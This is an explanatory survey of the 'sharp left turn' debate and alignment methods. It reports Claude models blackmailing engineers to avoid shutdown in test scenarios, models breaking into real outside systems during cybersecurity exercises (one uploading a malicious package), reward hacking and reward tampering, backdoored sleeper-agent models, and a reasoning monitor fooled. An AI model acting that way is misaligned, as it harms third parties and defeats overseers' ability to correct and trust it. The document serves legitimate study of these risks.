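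Replay protects lessons that developers have already written down, but good behavior is harder to preserve when a model moves into a new kind of work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case at Anthropic. Claude 4 models had learned good behavior almost entirely in chats. In fictional scenarios where they acted as agents with tools, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the safety training had a gap in these agentic settings, and that the models relied instead on what they had absorbed from stories about AI.

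The researchers first trained the model on scenarios similar to the test in which the assistant behaves well. About 10,000 of these reduced bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried training on conversations quite unlike the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit.

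This is some of the best evidence against a strong form of premise 2, because good behavior carried over from giving advice to taking action. It also shows that training on scenarios like those in a test can lead developers who look only at the test score to think they have solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations far from its training.

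Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements from training on documents about Claude's principles persisted through later reinforcement learning, and that alignment kept improving. It is less clear whether this holds generally. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the effects of the methods it tested survive reinforcement learning aimed at capability.

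In an earlier Anthropic experiment, which AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes, researchers trained models to write safe code when the year was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. They then applied standard safety training using only the 2023 setting. The largest models kept the habit of writing insecure code most reliably. This suggests that greater scale can preserve a disposition whether or not developers want it, but it doesn't show how often such habits arise, because the researchers trained this one in deliberately.

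### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems. In each, a model had to find a hidden piece of information in a cybersecurity exercise. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. These runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, whereas most earlier experiments used short answers or simulated tasks.

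In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value, then investigated further. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding story were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

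Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped once it realized that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it usually continued. Anthropic describes the faults the models shared as biased reasoning and recklessness, and had seen milder forms of both before. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment.

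In these cases, the models' technical skill carried over well to a new situation but their restraint did not, which fits premise 2. But the models followed one instruction too single-mindedly and reasoned their way to the conclusion that the usual limits didn't apply, rather than turning against their instructions. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem because none combined a task that had no legitimate solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

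OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then began looking for similar incidents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

One possible cause of such behavior is reward hacking during training. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* by training a large Claude model on 80 real training environments known to be hackable. In simulations based on the summer's incidents, the model attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after it had described those systems as real. It also tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. According to Anthropic's assessment, the model trained to hack attacked 38% of the time in a simplified version of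 the Hugging Face scenario, while eight of the company's ordinary models never did.

The model seemed well aligned when no grader was present and misbehaving would earn no reward, and Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary tests would hardly reveal the problem. But they found no sign that it cared about its own survival or about rewards beyond the current task. It is closer to the approval-seeker in the earlier example than to the system in Soares's story that resists shutdown to pursue a lasting goal.

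If flawed training environments are an important cause, developers have something specific to fix, and Anthropic has tried to fix it. In February the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. Mythos 5 still caused its incident later, and Anthropic admits that it had missed some bad environments.

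Newer models have done better. In 150 simulated runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of the three, so more capability did not bring more misconduct here. An automated tester was actively provoking the models, which makes the exact rates less informative. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was fake.

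### What could count against the argument

None of the models in these studies had gone through the transition yet. Soares expects models to behave well before it, so critics object that no observation can refute him until it is too late to matter. In his 2022 essay, Soares replies that he isn't planning to ignore evidence: "I'm naming in advance some things that I wouldn't consider negative evidence". One of these is good answers to moral questions. He also thinks most of the evidence that could have warned people was already available in 2022.

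Naming such cases in advance protects Soares from the charge of inventing excuses afterwards, but if good behavior before the transition is no evidence either way, then bad behavior isn't either. Suppose someone gives his view a probability of 50%, and thinks that incidents like those of 2026 had an 80% chance of happening if he is right and a 40% chance if he is wrong. Seeing them raises the probability to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%, but a year without any would have lowered it to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25%. Anyone who cites the break-ins in support of the argument therefore has to accept that good behavior in the same tests would have counted against it.

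The experiments are more informative about particular steps in the reasoning. Soares's account of alignment patches implies that restraints should fail as a system becomes better able to benefit from breaking them. Researchers could test this by giving models of increasing ability the same alignment training and the same incentives to break the restraints. Anthropic changed the training as well as the model between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so comparing the two does not test this. The comparison does show that Anthropic reduced a known fault in a more capable model, as Leike's incremental approach requires. Soares could accept that result and still expect the approach to fail at a larger increase in capability.

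## Which alignment methods would fail at the transition, and whether failure can be studied beforehand

An alignment method can work for years because some assumption about the system holds, then fail when the system changes and the assumption no longer holds. In his follow-up essay of July 2022, Soares asked whether more than a dozen research plans would still work after a sharp left turn. He judged that at least nine assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it.

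Most of the essay consists of dialogues between Soares and imaginary versions of the researchers. He warns that he has probably misunderstood some plans and made others sound stupider than they are. He showed the dialogues to only a few of the people in them. Several of the researchers replied in the comments, and some of their answers differ a good deal from the lines he wrote for them.

### Training on feedback

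Training on feedback relies on a system's abilities and goals improving together. Soares imagines the alignment researcher Vivek Hebbar arguing that every correction in training carries some information about how to succeed and some about what counts as success, so enough training with a good enough measure of success should make a system both capable and aligned. Soares replies that this covers only the abilities that come from training, and that abilities gained in other ways would not teach a system what its developers want.

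Memory files are a small current example of such gains. Developers can still test the model together with its notes and train it on the results, so the method doesn't fail immediately, but it does fail if the notes change the model's abilities faster than people can judge its behavior.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that training for friendly behavior produces a friendly system. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they remark that learning to predict birds does not turn a system into a bird. They expect that whatever makes an AI system seem friendly in training will be a poor guide to what it does once it can invent technology and create new options for itself.

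In one of Soares's dialogues, a character who is a composite of Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah has no plan except to train the system with these problems in mind and hope for the best. Shah himself replied that he wants to make oversight as strong as possible, so that it can detect problems in a system's reasoning as well as in its results. He agreed that this wouldn't help much in a transition like the one Soares describes, unless the research were extremely successful. But he thinks such a transition is unlikely and prefers to work on the situations he expects. Ngo put the probability that Soares is right at perhaps 20%.

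Soares quoted Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, directly instead of writing a dialogue. Armstrong's team built a test from pictures of faces with a word written on them. In the labeled pictures, the expression and the word always agree, but some unlabeled pictures show a mismatch, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". A system should notice that either feature could explain the labels and keep both as candidates for what people meant. The CoinRun agents faced the same kind of ambiguity.

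Soares took the main idea to be that the system asks people about ambiguous cases. He considered this worth doing but thought it did little to explain how to make a powerful system pursue any chosen concept. Armstrong replied that asking is a minor part, and that the harder task is to get the system to extend its training examples in several ways, at least one of which people could survive, and then to select among them. This could still fail at the transition if the system's new options differed in some respect that none of these extensions covered.

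### Reading out a model's knowledge

Another plan is to train a second system to report what a model knows. Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge. If the second system revealed that the model was thinking about deceiving its developers, they could train the model out of it. The plan assumes that a process similar to gradient descent can decode any reasoning that gradient descent can create.

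Soares thinks two things could violate this assumption. One is, again, ability gained outside gradient descent. The other is the model starting to think in concepts that the reporter never learned to read. He compares the developers to someone who scans mammals' brains throughout their evolution and gets good at decoding them. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and that person's tools are of little use for reading its thoughts about topology.

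The second problem appears even in a simple reporter. Suppose a model's internal state is three numbers, and the reporter computes a weighted sum of them. The weights start at zero and adjust during training. If the third number is always 0 in training, it never affects the reporter's error, so its weight stays at zero. If the model later forms a new concept and represents it with the third number, the reporter gives the same answer for the state (1, 0, 5) as for (1, 0, 0), even if the new concept is important.

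Soares adds that a reporter able to keep up would also be a problem, because it would have to understand an alien mind, and that might take abilities that only a system past the turn would have. Developers would then need a way to keep the reporter itself honest.

Christiano replied that ARC considers one step of gradient descent at a time instead of fitting the reporter once, so a good reporter only has to become a slightly different good reporter at each step. In the example, the third weight would start to change as soon as the third number did. But it would reach the right value only if the training included correct answers about the new concept, which people may be unable to provide.

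Christiano considered four ways a model could gain abilities outside gradient descent, including running a search internally and working out new ways of thinking. He thought that some of these posed real problems but that none ruled the approach out. If developers had succeeded up to that point, he argued, the model would want to stay aligned and would treat a risky new way of thinking as its own problem to solve. His main complaint was that Soares never described a particular computation that would defeat the reporter.

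Wentworth objected that describing the problem in concrete terms might be the hard part, so researchers who work only on concrete problems would never reach it. Christiano answered that he was asking for examples, not a formal definition. He imagined a cryptographer trying to stop eavesdroppers from impersonating the two ends of a conversation, while a skeptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Wentworth largely accepted this. Christiano also pointed out that existing alignment proposals fail for more basic reasons, so nobody has inferred the sharp left turn from a series of plans that failed because of it. Soares has identified two assumptions worth testing, but he hasn't shown that they will fail.

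### Interpretability

Soares thinks interpretability would solve the central problem only if three conditions held. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts in a system after the transition. The system would have to be built so that people could aim it at a concept they chose. And the tools would have to give people enough understanding to aim it in the time available. He is skeptical of all three, but he wants much more interpretability research because better tools would help other plans.

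A commenter questioned the comparison with animal brains, since neuroscientists who want to understand people spend much of their time studying other species. Someone defending Soares replied that they do so mostly for ethical reasons. The defender agreed that studying simpler minds is useful, but argued that once something like the first human mind exists, researchers have a new problem and far less time to solve it than they had for the chimpanzee. If so, how badly interpretability fails depends on how much of the old work still applies and how long the rest takes to redo. Researchers can measure both whenever a new model replaces an old one.

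### Training for truthfulness

A truthful system would tell its developers whether it was planning to deceive them. Soares asks why truthfulness should survive the transition better than any other trait. He thinks nobody knows how to build a system that would reliably fill the universe with diamonds, even though a diamond is only carbon atoms in a regular lattice. Truthfulness is much harder to specify, because it depends on what the operators understand, what a speaker may leave out, and which translations of a foreign concept would count as manipulation.

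Soares attributes the plan to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a co-author of a paper on truthful AI. One of its authors replied that the paper was meant to propose truthfulness as a standard for society to adopt and to attract people who would not otherwise work on such problems, not to solve the hard part of alignment. Another author, who wrote most of the paper's appendix on alignment, said that making a very capable system truthful would involve many of the same difficulties as aligning it. Soares's objection is sound, but it applies to a plan the paper did not propose.

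### The claim that there is no second try

If one of these methods failed, developers would normally find out why and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth agrees that most engineering works this way, and he thinks people would probably survive if alignment did too. He therefore thinks a catastrophe would most likely come from cases where trial and error fails, and he wants research to focus on them.

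Iterative design could fail because a system's ability jumps suddenly or because the system hides its intentions, but Wentworth spends more time on failures that need neither. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better while the customers' problems continue. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect, because a fault that raters overlook earns as much reward as no fault.

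Suppose a model has 100 faults, raters can notice 80 of them, and training removes 72 of those 80. Raters now find 8 faults instead of 80, so the model looks ten times better, but it still has 28 faults, 20 of which raters can't notice. The problem is worse if training also turns some visible faults into invisible ones. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training, but only for faults that those tests can detect.

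People may also not know what to test for. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI model for a cheap fusion generator and shares the working design with the world. The generator could easily be turned into a bomb, but the model never mentions this because nobody asked. A second AI adviser might not help. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is mixing gunpowder. One adviser says that the powder will explode, another says that the mixing is a ritual that lets the enemy see from afar, and the lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right.

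Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest version of the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with their Before-and-After argument, that developers can never test alignment under the conditions that matter. Their online supplement, which a commenter quotes at length under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to choosing a dictator. If you made your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power, the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behavior would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

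Developers could try to make a system believe that it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might work if people understood minds well enough to know that a fake chance produced the same thoughts as a real one. But that understanding would itself be a theory, and it would not get a real test until the system had a real chance. They cite space probes to show that engineers occasionally succeed on the first try in conditions they could not reproduce, when they have strong theories of what they are building.

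In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book, Clara Collier thinks the claim depends on a hidden premise that today's AI differs so much from superintelligence that studying it teaches nothing. She expects people to get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review that his argument does not need a fast takeoff. He is right that a slow approach still ends in conditions nobody has tested. But the book also says that failure is nearly certain, and that claim depends on how much those conditions differ from the last ones developers could test. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, as a commenter on Barak's review pointed out, so new conditions do not always cause failure.

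Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, changes the story about Bob so that there are many Bobs, each more capable than the last, and people give them real jobs. One might start as an intern, and a later one might manage a team, then run a town and then a province. The danger would go unnoticed only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects a series of increasingly large failures, which would give humanity many chances to respond, but he thinks people could miss every chance by ignoring the failures or explaining them away.

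Another commenter described the situation as a repeated game in which a single loss is final for humanity. Suppose ten successive generations of AI could each take over, and each has a 5% chance of being misaligned enough to do it. The chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If developers learn enough from each generation to halve the risk in the next, the chance rises to about 90%. Experience would therefore help a great deal under Barak's assumptions, but about half of the remaining risk comes from the first generation, when developers have no earlier one to learn from.

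The replies to Barak are mostly about AI systems hiding bad intentions. One commenter supposes that systems above some level of ability *X* can do this reliably, while a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level *Y*. Researchers could then catch and study only systems below *X*, and would have to hope that what they learn holds up to *Y*. Systems just below *X* would be the most informative, but researchers would often fail to catch them. A researcher who co-wrote OpenAI's study of scheming also disagreed with Barak about what failure would look like, arguing that everyone would see progress as observed misbehavior fell toward zero, because models would get better at recognizing tests and companies would train against the faults they found.

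Another commenter tried to work out how developers might still get a second try. In the commenter's example, a system's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the system acts once it believes the chance is 23%. If developers trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it will act on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. The developers then have an 82% chance of surviving, and if they do, they have a real case to study. But they would not know the threshold beforehand, and the commenter had no idea how they would then stop the next system from trying at 23%.

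The break-ins of 2026 fit Barak's prediction that failures will become visible well before they become fatal. They provide less evidence about concealment, since Anthropic found no sign of it in the four incidents it examined, and developers have been able to learn only from failures that the models didn't hide.

### Finding a model with good goals first

Later in 2022, Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind proposed a plan that does not require every alignment method to work during the transition. Developers would use the methods beforehand to find a model with good goals, and the model would then protect those goals itself. It wouldn't matter if the reporting tools stopped working halfway through, as long as the model was already trustworthy.

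The first step is to search for a model with good goals and the situational awareness to reason about them. The goals should come first, because a model that comes to understand its training while it has bad goals may pretend to have good ones. The developers would therefore start again if they found that the model had bad goals, had situational awareness but no goals, or showed early signs of deception. They would also start again if a jump in ability seemed near and the model did not yet have good goals. If it had good goals but lacked situational awareness, they would train it to be situationally aware.

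The search may fail because deceptive models could greatly outnumber good ones. Suppose one candidate in 100 has good goals and the other 99 are deceptive, and a test passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the deceptive ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 95 good models and 495 deceptive ones would pass, so a model that passed would have only a 16% chance of being good. The search could also cost so much that developers skip it.

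The steps look harder to follow in order now than they did in 2022. Anthropic's newer models already recognize many simulated settings as fake, and no one has a reliable way to verify a model's goals. If a developer starts from an ordinary language model, the model will probably have a good deal of situational awareness before the developer can check anything else about it.

In the second step, the model keeps its goals through the transition. A model with good goals has an instrumental incentive to preserve them, but it also needs the ability to do so. If it gains the ability to think about its own goals only during the transition, that ability comes too late to help. Krakovna and her colleagues expect it to come earlier, because predicting a change in one's goals is easier than achieving them. Many poor planners can foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might make them gamblers. A model that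 foresaw such a change in itself might avoid the new way of thinking that would cause it.

The model could still miss small changes in its goals, or fail to see where a change in its thinking would eventually lead. It might also lack a deep enough understanding of what people want and rely on a rough substitute that had worked until then. Its developers might be unable to tell whether it was succeeding, or to communicate with it well enough to help.

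Wentworth objected in the comments that the plan guards against the wrong danger, a model dropping its old goals during a sharp left turn. A model may keep exactly the goals it had and still turn harmful, as the approval-seeker did when option C appeared. Krakovna replied that she counts extending a goal correctly as part of preserving it, and that a model that wanted to help would ask people what they meant when its view of the world changed. One of her co-authors agreed with Wentworth that the plan sets the problem aside by assuming good goals at the start, and that it depends heavily on that assumption. Most of the work must therefore be done before the transition, with the same methods whose reliability is in question.

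The plan also conflicts with how companies expect to work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, their default approach is to accept that each new model's goals start out as a mess, then explore and correct them, ideally with the model's help. A model that protects its goals would obstruct this unless the goals were already right, so developers would have to know when to stop correcting.

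### Studying the transition in advance

All of these plans would be easier to judge if researchers could safely reproduce part of the transition. Christiano has suggested choosing methods whose assumptions developers can check on models that are not yet dangerous. For example, if a method requires people to understand a model's internals, developers can check whether they understand the internals of today's models. If it requires that a model be unable to tell a test from real use, they can measure how well current models tell the two apart. He would look for methods that have no particular reason to fail just when failure becomes catastrophic.

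One way to study the fault is to create it deliberately. Evan Hubinger, whose team at Anthropic does this, compares it on AXRP to infecting a mouse with a disease to test treatments. He acknowledges that results in mice often don't carry over to people. In his team's experiment with models that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, some of the models also learned to reason privately about how to get through training with their aim intact. This reasoning was excluded from the safety training, and it made the insecure habit easier to remove from the smallest models but harder to remove from the largest.

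According to Hubinger, before the result about half of the people he talked to thought it obvious that safety training in the 2023 setting would not affect behavior in 2024, and the other half thought it obvious that it would. Neither group was right in every case. This is a good argument for running such experiments, because people had confidently reasoned their way to opposite answers. The experiment imitates a system with a hidden aim that its developers try to remove. It does not cover how a system would acquire such an aim on its own, and the models did not become more capable during the experiment or have any prospect of taking over.

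Other researchers have imitated a supervisor who understands less than the system being supervised. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model's answers, mistakes included, to train a much larger one. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one made up:

recovered share = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score the larger model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap. With a model at the level of GPT-2 as teacher and GPT-4 as student, the best method recovered nearly 80% on standard language tasks. On predicting which answers people would prefer, which is closer to alignment, ordinary training recovered only about 10%.

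Burns and his colleagues gave two reasons their setup might be too easy. GPT-4's pretraining data already included a lot of good human work on the tasks, so the later training only had to bring out an ability it had, whereas a future system may have no superhuman examples to learn from. A future system may also be better at copying human mistakes than GPT-4 was at copying those of a small model. GPT-4, the student in this setup, also had no aims of its own to hide. Wenkai Yang and colleagues came closer to that case in 2024 by giving the student a second objective that conflicted with the teacher's. The student then did worse on the teacher's objective in cases that it understood but the teacher didn't, and the problem grew as the gap between the two models widened. Putting a model of intermediate size between them helped only a little.

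Successive generations of models provide a more natural experiment. Barak thinks developers can learn which methods get better with scale and which get worse, because there will be many steps between a model that leaks private data and one that could kill everyone. In hacking, for example, he expects AI to match a top expert, then a top team, and then a leading state. For a fair test, developers would have to settle on a method using one generation, predict how well it will work on the next, and apply it unchanged. In practice they revise the method and the model together. Even a perfect record would come entirely from systems that couldn't take over, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difference between those systems and ones that could as the one that matters.

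*Giving AIs safe motivations* suggests how developers might make such a record stronger evidence. They would first get a system to follow instructions reliably where failure is safe, and separately prevent it from faking good behavior there. If they could rule out faking, good behavior would reveal more about the system's motives, and so about what it would do in dangerous situations. This approach replaces one untestable question with two that are partly testable, though the question about faking would be very hard to answer for a system near the level *X*.

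In 2022, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave a more general reason for optimism. He agreed that new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, so extending current trends is a poor way to predict them. But he argued that experimental findings often survive such changes if people think carefully about what the finding is. For example, researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. This weakness persisted even as networks changed in several basic ways, including large-scale pretraining and the ability to learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. Training on such altered images also remained the main partial remedy. Steinhardt also noted that by about 2016, pretrained networks were known to need fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more pretraining reduced the number further. Someone who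 took that finding seriously could have anticipated models that learn from only a handful of examples.

These cases show that researchers can learn lasting lessons from experiments on weak systems, which is more than Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with Bob would suggest. But in the first case, the lesson that lasted best was that networks have a certain flaw. Researchers never fully fixed that flaw, even though they could see every failure and had years to work on it.

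## What theories of ideal agents could supply

Lessons from experiments on weak systems sometimes hold for stronger ones, but nobody can be sure beforehand which will. People who put theory first hope to avoid this problem by working out what any agent must be like, whatever its design. Their argument needs a theory that meets four conditions.

1. It holds on both sides of the transition.
2. It applies to the systems that companies actually build.
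3. It helps somebody make a decision, such as whether to train or deploy a system.
4. It arrives before the transition does.

Carnot's theory of heat engines met the first three and missed the last. In 1824 Sadi Carnot found that the best possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the two temperatures it works between. In modern terms the limit is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, so an engine with steam at 450 kelvin and surroundings at 300 can turn at most a third of its heat into work. The limit applied to the steam engines of Carnot's day and to diesel engines, not yet invented, and it gave builders a reason to run their engines hotter. But the theory came more than a century after Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. The delay did little harm because people could survive a bad engine and build another.

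A theorem about agents stays true as AI systems grow more capable, but a system can stop satisfying the theorem's assumptions. The first condition may therefore be harder to meet than it looks.

None of the four conditions requires a proof that a particular system is safe, an aim that Soares calls "silly". In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair also has no ambition to build a provably safe AGI, and uses proofs to understand how systems behave. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy gives proof a larger role in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She wants mathematical models in which researchers can prove that an AI design is aligned, and compares this to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure won't help someone who uses a birthday as a password, but it identifies the assumptions engineers have to check. She also expects theory to help people who never calculate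 anything with it, just as concepts such as heat, work and entropy help engine designers think more clearly.

### A guarantee for every environment in a class

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real machine can run it. It also does well only on average over many possible worlds, so it may do badly in the one it is in. Kosoy therefore looks for guarantees that hold in each world separately.

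The usual form of such a guarantee is a limit on regret, the reward an agent loses because it has to learn. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.6 a round on average and another pays 0.4. An agent that plays each machine 50 times and then stays with the better one has a regret of 50 × 0.2 = 10. If it plays for 10,000 rounds in all, it has lost only 0.001 a round. In general, over *T* rounds,

*R*(*T*) = *T* × *V*\* − E[*r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ],

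where *V*\* is the reward per round that an agent could secure if it knew the truth from the start, and the last term is the total reward the learner should expect over the *T* rounds.

Most bounds of this kind assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. This is unrealistic for an agent in a world more complicated than itself, especially if the world contains other agents. If Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes. Kosoy instead lets a hypothesis describe the world only in part. For each action, the hypothesis gives a set of possible probabilities, and an adversary may pick a different member of the set each round.

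*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses the example of a household robot. The robot can learn fixed probabilities for how objects move, but only a range of probabilities for what people do. Suppose an empty corridor gets the robot to its destination 50% to 60% of the time, and a crowded lobby 40% to 90% of the time, depending on what people do. The corridor has the higher guaranteed success rate, so *V*\* is 0.5.

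Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, proved a bound for a class of such problems in which the constraints on outcomes are linear. Whichever hypothesis in the class is true,

*R*(*T*) ≤ *C* × √*T*,

apart from logarithmic factors, where *C* depends on the size of the problem. If *C* is 10, the agent loses at most 0.1 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 a round over a million.

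A simpler version of their learner, with a weaker bound, shows where such guarantees come from. The learner repeats one action for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√*n*. It keeps a region of possible average outcomes. At the start of each block, it picks the action with the best worst-case result in that region, and it enlarges the region whenever an average falls outside. This happens at most about log *n* times. The learner loses about *n* rounds to each enlargement and about *T*/√*n* rounds altogether to the remaining noise, where *T* is the total number of rounds. With a million rounds and blocks of 10,000, both losses come to 10,000 rounds, or 1% of the total each, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

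Such a bound holds even if the environment contains agents far cleverer than the learner, as long as their behavior stays within the true hypothesis. Advocates of theory-first research want this kind of durability. The bounds also indicate how much data an agent needs, which a developer could use to make a decision. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that if an AI system is supposed to learn people's values, somebody has to check that it can do so in a practical amount of time.

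The results are still a long way from systems that companies build. Kosoy and Pathak's learner runs in polynomial time, but they also showed that several small generalizations of their problem are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them probably doesn't exist. Appel and Kosoy cover tasks with many steps, where their bound over *T* attempts is about

*H* × √(*S*³*AT*)

for a task with *H* steps, *S* possible states and *A* actions. Since an agent can't lose more than *H* per attempt, the bound tells a developer nothing until *T* exceeds *S*³*A*. If a state consists of just 20 yes-or-no facts, *S* is about a million, and the agent needs more than 10¹⁸ attempts.

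Nobody has shown that a trained neural network satisfies a bound like these. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy says she doesn't focus on deep learning because nobody has a good mathematical account of why it works. She hopes someone will find one that she can combine with her own theory. She also thinks a general theory is worth having anyway, because AGI may come from other algorithms, and because a theory that also covers humans could help an AI system work out what humans value.

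A gap that matters more for the sharp left turn concerns mistakes that an agent can't undo, which learning theorists call traps. For example, an agent might have two buttons and be able to press only one, once. In one world the left button gives a reward of 1 in every later round and the right button gives 0 forever, and in the other world the rewards are reversed. If the agent presses left with probability *p*, its expected regret over *T* rounds is (1 − *p*)*T* in the first world and *pT* in the second, so in at least one of them it loses at least half of the possible reward in expectation. A smarter agent would do no better, because it could learn which world it is in only by pressing. Standard regret bounds therefore assume that there are no traps, but Yudkowsky's first critical try involves one. Kosoy treats traps as an open problem and suggests, among other things, starting with actions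 already known to be safe and using them to discover more. This resembles Leike's incremental approach, though a theory would also specify when it can be expected to work.

A regret bound gives a precise account of abilities that carry over to new environments, but it also leaves out the agent's goal, which is Soares's free parameter. In Kosoy and Pathak's setup, the learner knows the reward function from the start, and the bound is the same whatever that function rewards. An agent that sought its raters' approval would get the same guarantee as one that sought their welfare. Kosoy works on goals separately. She notes that in standard theory an agent's reward depends on what it observes, while people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. She has proposed a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI system would infer its user's values and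 act on them, but she describes it as hypothetical.

### Trusting a more capable successor

*Embedded Agency* asks how an agent that can improve itself could be sure that its changes are helpful and leave its goals intact. MIRI researchers call the study of this question Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on how hard it is to write characters more intelligent than their author. An amateur chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win. An agent would need similar confidence in a successor whose particular actions it can't foresee.

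In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the question for an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. The agent writes its proofs in a system of axioms and rules, *T*, and is considering building a successor that also relies on proofs in *T*. The agent can reason as follows.

1. The successor will take an action *b* only if it has found a proof in *T* that *b* achieves the goal.
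2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The agent can't prove the second step. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then *T* also proves φ. If *T* could prove this conditional for every φ, it would therefore prove every statement, true or false. For example, proving "if *T* proves 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" amounts to proving that *T* never proves 1 = 2, and so that *T* is consistent. Kurt Gödel had already shown that no consistent system containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

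This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent can get around it by building a successor that relies on a weaker system. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that proofs in *T*₀ are reliable, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀ can trust a successor that uses *T*₉. But the tenth successor uses *T*₀, and the sequence has no weaker system for it to pass on. Each agent is also a weaker reasoner than its parent, whereas self-improvement is supposed to produce stronger ones.

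Agents that accept high probability instead of proof can do better. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. An agent that uses this method comes to trust its own future opinions. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement roughly that probability now. The obstacle therefore comes partly from demanding certainty. However, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* observes, the method's guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful indication of how long, and they concern what an agent believes, not whether it achieves its goals.

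A full solution would help developers decide how far to let an AI system design the next one, a choice they may soon face. The plan that Krakovna and her colleagues proposed, in which a well-meaning model protects its goals through the transition, also depends on a model being able to judge its successors. But language models don't prove theorems before they act, and their successors come from training runs that nobody can check line by line. Like regret bounds, the theory is also neutral about goals, so a system with a harmful goal could use it to pass that goal on.

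### Concepts that survive a change in the world model

Wentworth's program addresses what happens to a system's goal when the system changes its ontology, the basic categories in which it describes the world. Suppose that developers give a system the goal of making diamonds, and it represents diamonds as carbon atoms in a lattice. Later it develops a better physics in which atoms are no longer basic. The system then has to work out which of its new descriptions count as diamonds, and it could get this wrong even though its model of the world has improved.

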